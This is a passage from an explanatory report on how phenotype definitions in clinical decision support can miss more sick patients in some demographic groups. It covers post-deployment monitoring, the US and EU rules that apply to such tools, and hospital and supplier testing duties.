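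It is also doubtful that resampling worked. The PheKB rule is fixed and does not depend on training data, yet its selection gap rose from 0.006 to 0.036 with resampling. This suggests that resampling changed the test patients as well as the training patients. If so, the small gap of 0.027 may come from a more balanced test set rather than a fairer model.

### Equal results on unequal labels

Even a well-chosen constraint works only as well as the labels it relies on. Suppose 300 people in each of two groups are ill, and the labels capture 80% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. Developers adjust a model until it finds 75% of the labelled cases in both groups. The model finds only 25% of the unlabelled cases, because those patients have fewer tests and codes in their records. Overall, it finds 65% of the ill people in group A and 55% in group B.

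| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases found | 180 of 240 | 135 of 180 |
| Unlabelled cases found | 15 of 60 | 30 of 120 |
| Measured sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| True sensitivity | 65% | 55% |

The developers would report having removed the gap, but the model would still miss 135 ill people in group B and 105 in group A. Raising measured sensitivity in both groups would not narrow this difference much, because it comes from ill people whom the labels count as healthy.

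The same problem arises when the label records the wrong thing for everyone. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four widely used models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They found no validation study that compared the models' performance for Black and white patients. They also objected to the label, since a return to hospital measures the use of care rather than the need for it. A patient who falls ill at home and cannot get back to hospital is counted as a good outcome. Equal accuracy across groups would not help that patient. The better remedy is a different label, as in the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

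### What to monitor after deployment

A hospital that compares only alerts and recorded diagnoses after deployment will repeat those developers' mistake. To detect the harm, it has to follow patients after an alert and look for illness among those who never triggered one.

*Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results from two trials of eRADAR, at Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). eRADAR is an algorithm that uses health records to find people at risk of undiagnosed dementia. It generally selected patients with scores in the top 15%, but at UCSF it selected the top 20% of Black patients so that it would be equally sensitive for them.

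Staff offered an assessment of memory and daily functioning to patients whose doctors were assigned to outreach in the trials. At UCSF, they offered visits in Spanish, Mandarin and Cantonese as well as English.

Only about 30% of the invited patients completed a visit, and about half of them had signs of undiagnosed cognitive impairment. Completion rates were 52% to 74% lower among older patients than among younger ones, and among Black, Asian and (at UCSF) Spanish-speaking patients than among white patients.

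Losses of this size can cancel the benefit of a carefully chosen threshold. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have undiagnosed dementia, and the algorithm selects 500 of them in each group. If 40% of those selected in the first group and 16% in the second complete the visit, the clinic assesses 200 people with dementia in one group and 80 in the other. An audit of the algorithm would show equal sensitivity of 50%, and the hospital would see the gap only if it also counted invitations, completed visits, diagnoses and treatment in each group.

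Clinicians can also respond differently to the same result depending on the patient's group. The checklist by Wang, Landers and colleagues cites an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, some of which included an estimated risk of reoffending. Adding the estimate lowered the probability of prison from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. A hospital can check for a similar effect by comparing how often doctors act on alerts for patients who have the same score but belong to different groups.

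To find missed cases, the hospital needs to assess a random sample of patients who triggered no alert, using the same method in every group. If 5% of them are ill, 200 assessments per group would measure that share to within about three percentage points. This is enough to detect a large difference, such as 5% in one group and 15% in another, but not a small one. People who decline the assessment may be those with the least contact with doctors, so staff would have to try to reach them by telephone or in person and report how many they never reached.

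Testing rates and missing inputs also need regular checks, because a model can become less fair without any change to its code. If a clinic stops offering interpreters, or doctors order fewer tests for patients with low predicted risks, the records become less complete before anything looks wrong in the alerts. Chang and Wiens recommend evaluating a model like theirs before anyone relies on it, for example by running it silently alongside the clinicians. The model cannot influence who gets tested during that period, so the hospital can record each group's testing rates as a baseline for when the alerts begin.

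## What the law and hospitals require

No federal rule in the United States requires a hospital to measure whether a phenotype definition misses more sick people in one demographic group than in another. Several rules are relevant, but most regulate the finished tool and cover the definition inside it only in some circumstances. The European Union's AI Act goes further, although its data requirements do not apply yet.

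| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Hand-written definition that triggers an alert | Definition that labels training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination rule (US) | In force | Covered, but the duty to look for risk depends on the tool's inputs | Same |
| Certification of record software (US) | Disclosure duties end on 28 December | Brief disclosure only | Indirectly, through disclosures about training data |
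| Medical device law (US) | In force, with guidance revised in January | Usually outside | Only if the tool is a device |
| AI Act (EU) | Data duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Usually outside | Covered if the system is high-risk |

### The US anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a regulation on "patient care decision support tools", known by its number, 45 CFR 92.210. The text appears in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), part of the government's online edition of its regulations. It imposes three duties on an organisation that uses such tools:

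- It must not discriminate through its use of them.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each tool it identifies.

The first duty took effect in July 2024 and the other two in May 2025. All three apply to hospitals, clinics, insurers and doctors' practices that receive federal money, including Medicare payments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). They don't apply to a software company without federal funding, even if it alone knows how its definitions work.

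The regulation covers any "tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that supports clinical decisions, whether or not it is automated. HHS includes flowcharts, calculators and screening tools, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. A phenotype definition that triggers alerts fits this description.

The duty to look for risk is much narrower because it depends on the tool's inputs. The earlier eye examination reminder used only an HbA1c result and the date of the last examination, so it could miss twice as many Black patients as white patients and the hospital would still have no duty to look. If the hospital limited the reminder to patients over 40, age would become an input and the second duty would apply. The hospital would then have to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, and the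 text does not limit that to age discrimination. Many predictive models use age or sex, so the second duty covers them even if they omit race.

The test therefore covers some attempts to correct bias but misses some of its causes. A hospital that sets a separate threshold for Black patients to equalise sensitivity, as UCSF did with eRADAR, uses race as an input and must examine the tool. A hospital whose definition requires a prescription that Black patients are less likely to receive may not have to. DLA Piper similarly criticises the rule for not directly addressing implicit bias, which the firm considers responsible for much of the bias in medical AI.

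The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts", and HHS explained in a letter about artificial intelligence that the rule does not prescribe which steps an organisation must take. When it issued the rule, the department listed factors its investigators may consider, including the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating its tools. A large teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic. But an organisation may find it easier to defend itself if the developer never mentioned a problem, which gives it little reason to ask about one.

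The wording of 92.210 had not changed as of July 2026, but it is weaker in practice. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi set aside the parts of the wider rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, so a complaint that a definition misses more transgender patients would now be harder to bring under the rule. Earlier that year, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a policy harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Most biased phenotype definitions would fall into that category because they apply the same criteria to everyone.

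### Disclosure rules that end this month

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies medical record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

A 2024 rule, HTI-1, added requirements for predictive tools supplied with certified software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training or example data. This includes trained phenotype models but not rules that people wrote by hand. Developers had to disclose much less about those hand-written rules.

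From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarises them as who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. The attributes that dealt directly with bias included the criteria for selecting patients for the training data, how well those patients represented the intended population, and what the developer had done to make the output fair. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

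These attributes came closer than any other American requirement to covering the phenotype definition, but they did not specifically include the value set behind a training label. A developer could disclose that a model predicted diabetes within a year without listing the codes, drugs and test results used to define diabetes. A hospital reading the card could learn that 12% of the training patients were Black but not that patients were labeled diabetic only if they had a prescription.

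ONC's HTI-5 rule removes both the source attributes and the risk management duty. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the duties formally remain in force until then. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still abolishes model cards.

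ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. The first claim is probably right, but according to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. Unlike a doctor on a night shift, a purchasing committee may have weeks to compare products and study the data a model was trained on.

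The last argument is even weaker, because a hospital's efforts under the anti-discrimination rule depend partly on what the developer has told it, and HTI-1 was the rule that required developers to provide that information. Much decision support also falls outside the FDA's authority.

### When decision support is a medical device

Congress narrowed that authority in 2016. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria, which CITI Program, a training organisation, summarises:

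1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from measuring devices.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data or recognised clinical references.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without driving it.
4. It allows the professional to understand the reasons for a recommendation.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. This guidance replaced a 2022 version in January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the earlier version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it held back useful software by adding conditions without a clear basis in the statute. The agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in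 the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for such substantial changes.

An eye examination reminder that shows the doctor the patient's HbA1c result and the relevant guideline would probably meet all four criteria. A trained model that reports an 82% chance of undiagnosed diabetes without giving reasons would probably fail the fourth criterion. Software that analyses the continuous signal from a pulse oximeter would fail the first. Tools that make recommendations directly to patients are generally devices, because the exemption covers advice to professionals.

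The fourth criterion can protect a patient a definition wrongly selects. If a reminder lists metformin as its only evidence of diabetes, the doctor can see that the patient takes it for polycystic ovary syndrome and ignore the reminder. But the criterion doesn't help a patient the definition misses, because the doctor gets no recommendation to review. A hand-written definition can therefore be completely transparent and fall outside device law, yet still miss a larger share of sick people in one group than in another.

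Even when a tool is a device, the FDA might not detect a biased phenotype definition in its review if the developer used the same definition to train and test the tool. The FDA would be more likely to detect the bias if the developer had tested the tool against chart review or a survey and reported results separately for each demographic group.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act's main data requirements apply to developers of "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires their training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent them, and identify gaps in the data.

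Two of Article 10's provisions apply directly to phenotype definitions. Developers must manage how they label their data and state their assumptions about what the data measure. A company would have to write down its assumption if it used medical costs to measure need, as in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, or if it counted everyone without a diabetes code as free of diabetes. Article 10 also specifically mentions biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the feedback loop between low predicted risks and fewer tests.

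The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, or which measure developers should compare, such as sensitivity or predictive value. It also generally excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A European hospital could therefore use a hand-written definition to trigger alerts without Article 10 applying, but the article would apply if a developer used the same definition to label data for a high-risk model.

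None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes software for emergency patient triage. The date for high-risk AI built into products regulated by other EU safety laws is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act as adopted in 2024 put medical devices that need an outside assessment in this second group, which would include much diagnostic software.

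The amendments may make testing easier in the meantime. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive details such as ethnicity and health, so a developer may hesitate to compare results across ethnic groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias. Even when the comparison is legal, it is difficult in practice because many patients' records don't include their ethnicity.

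### How many hospitals test their tools

American hospitals report more testing than the law requires. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their record software. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that had more money or belonged to a larger system were more likely to do either. In the following year's survey, about three-quarters evaluated for bias, according to ONC's brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*.

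The rise is encouraging, but we can learn little about phenotype definitions from these figures. The hospitals reported their own practice, and a hospital could answer yes after comparing positive predictive values for a single model, which can hide a large gap in sensitivity. Because the surveys asked about predictive models, they would not show whether anyone had tested the hand-written definitions behind ordinary reminders.

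*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, November 2026) recommends that health system leaders respond to shrinking federal requirements by setting up oversight before they deploy a tool, demanding transparency from suppliers, building fairness into clinical routines, and making disparities visible. Runquist assigns specific decisions to specific leaders and provides a checklist to complete before buying a tool, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race or ancestry as an input. Small hospitals, and those that mainly serve people with little or no insurance, would follow a less demanding version.

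The proposals adapt existing frameworks, and Runquist presents them as a viewpoint rather than as trial results. Nobody has yet shown that hospitals miss fewer patients by following them. Runquist acknowledges that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

### When the supplier won't share the definition

A hospital that wants to examine a commercial tool often depends on the supplier to disclose the tool's phenotype definition. Suppliers may treat value sets and training labels as trade secrets, and from 28 December even the general disclosures about predictive tools will be voluntary. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with each update.

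For phenotype definitions, that list is not quite enough. A useful contract would also require:

- the full value set and the logic that joins its parts
- any requirement for earlier visits, prescriptions or a minimum length of record
- how the software treats missing data
- the definition that supplied the training label, if the tool is a trained model
- sensitivity in each demographic group, and the reference standard behind it

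If the supplier refuses, the hospital can test the tool from outside by running it on its own records, reviewing a random sample of the patients it did not select, and comparing missed cases across demographic groups. This can show that the tool misses more Spanish-speaking patients, for example, but not whether the cause is a required prescription, a missing family history or a training label. Without knowing the cause, the hospital can ask the supplier for a repair or stop using the tool, but it can't repair the definition.

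Outside testing also takes time. For a condition affecting one person in ten, reviewing enough charts to detect a 20-point gap in sensitivity between two groups would take about 267 hours.

### Stronger duties or lighter ones

The first argument for stronger duties is that patients and doctors are unlikely to notice a missing alert. Complaints will therefore reveal few biased definitions, so somebody has to look for them.

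There is also evidence that official checks find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Nonalgorithmic reports that the government sent compliance demands to four of its six suppliers in the first three months, over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. These records, which became public through a lawsuit, concern insurance decisions and are not broken down by demographic group, so they are only indirect evidence about clinical alerts.

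Opponents of stronger duties argue that the cost falls hardest on those least able to pay it. ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record software suppliers, expects several of the changes to help developers and the clinicians who use their products. ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit from model cards when it proposed removing them (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). But the savings estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost, and they had been in use for less than two years, a short time to demonstrate a benefit.

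Testing requirements can also do harm by delaying useful tools. After Johns Hopkins introduced its mandatory checklist for preventing blood clots, racial differences in treatment disappeared. If a testing requirement had delayed the checklist by a year, patients would have received unequal care for another year. A sensible rule would therefore require less evidence for a low-risk reminder than for a tool that withholds treatment.

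The objection about small hospitals is the strongest, because some of them cannot test locally. Suppose a hospital has 4,000 patients, 400 of them Black, and a condition affects 10% of each group. Even if the hospital read every chart, it would find only about 40 Black patients with the condition, half the number needed to reliably detect even a 20-point gap in sensitivity. A supplier with 100 such customers could pool about 4,000 cases among Black patients, so it makes more sense to require the supplier to run the main test.

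Pooled results can hide local failures, though. Because health systems used the long COVID code at such different rates, a definition based on it could work fairly well on average but fail almost completely in one hospital. Large health systems can reasonably test for this themselves. A small hospital could instead check what share of patients in each group have the data that a definition requires, such as an HbA1c result. With 400 patients in a group, it could measure that share to within about five percentage points without reviewing charts, if the supplier had told it which data to count.

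Disclosing the definition is therefore the easiest duty to defend, because it requires no new study and the supplier must already have the definition in computable form to run the software. Suppliers could reasonably ask hospitals to keep the definition confidential, although research groups already publish thousands of similar ones in open libraries.
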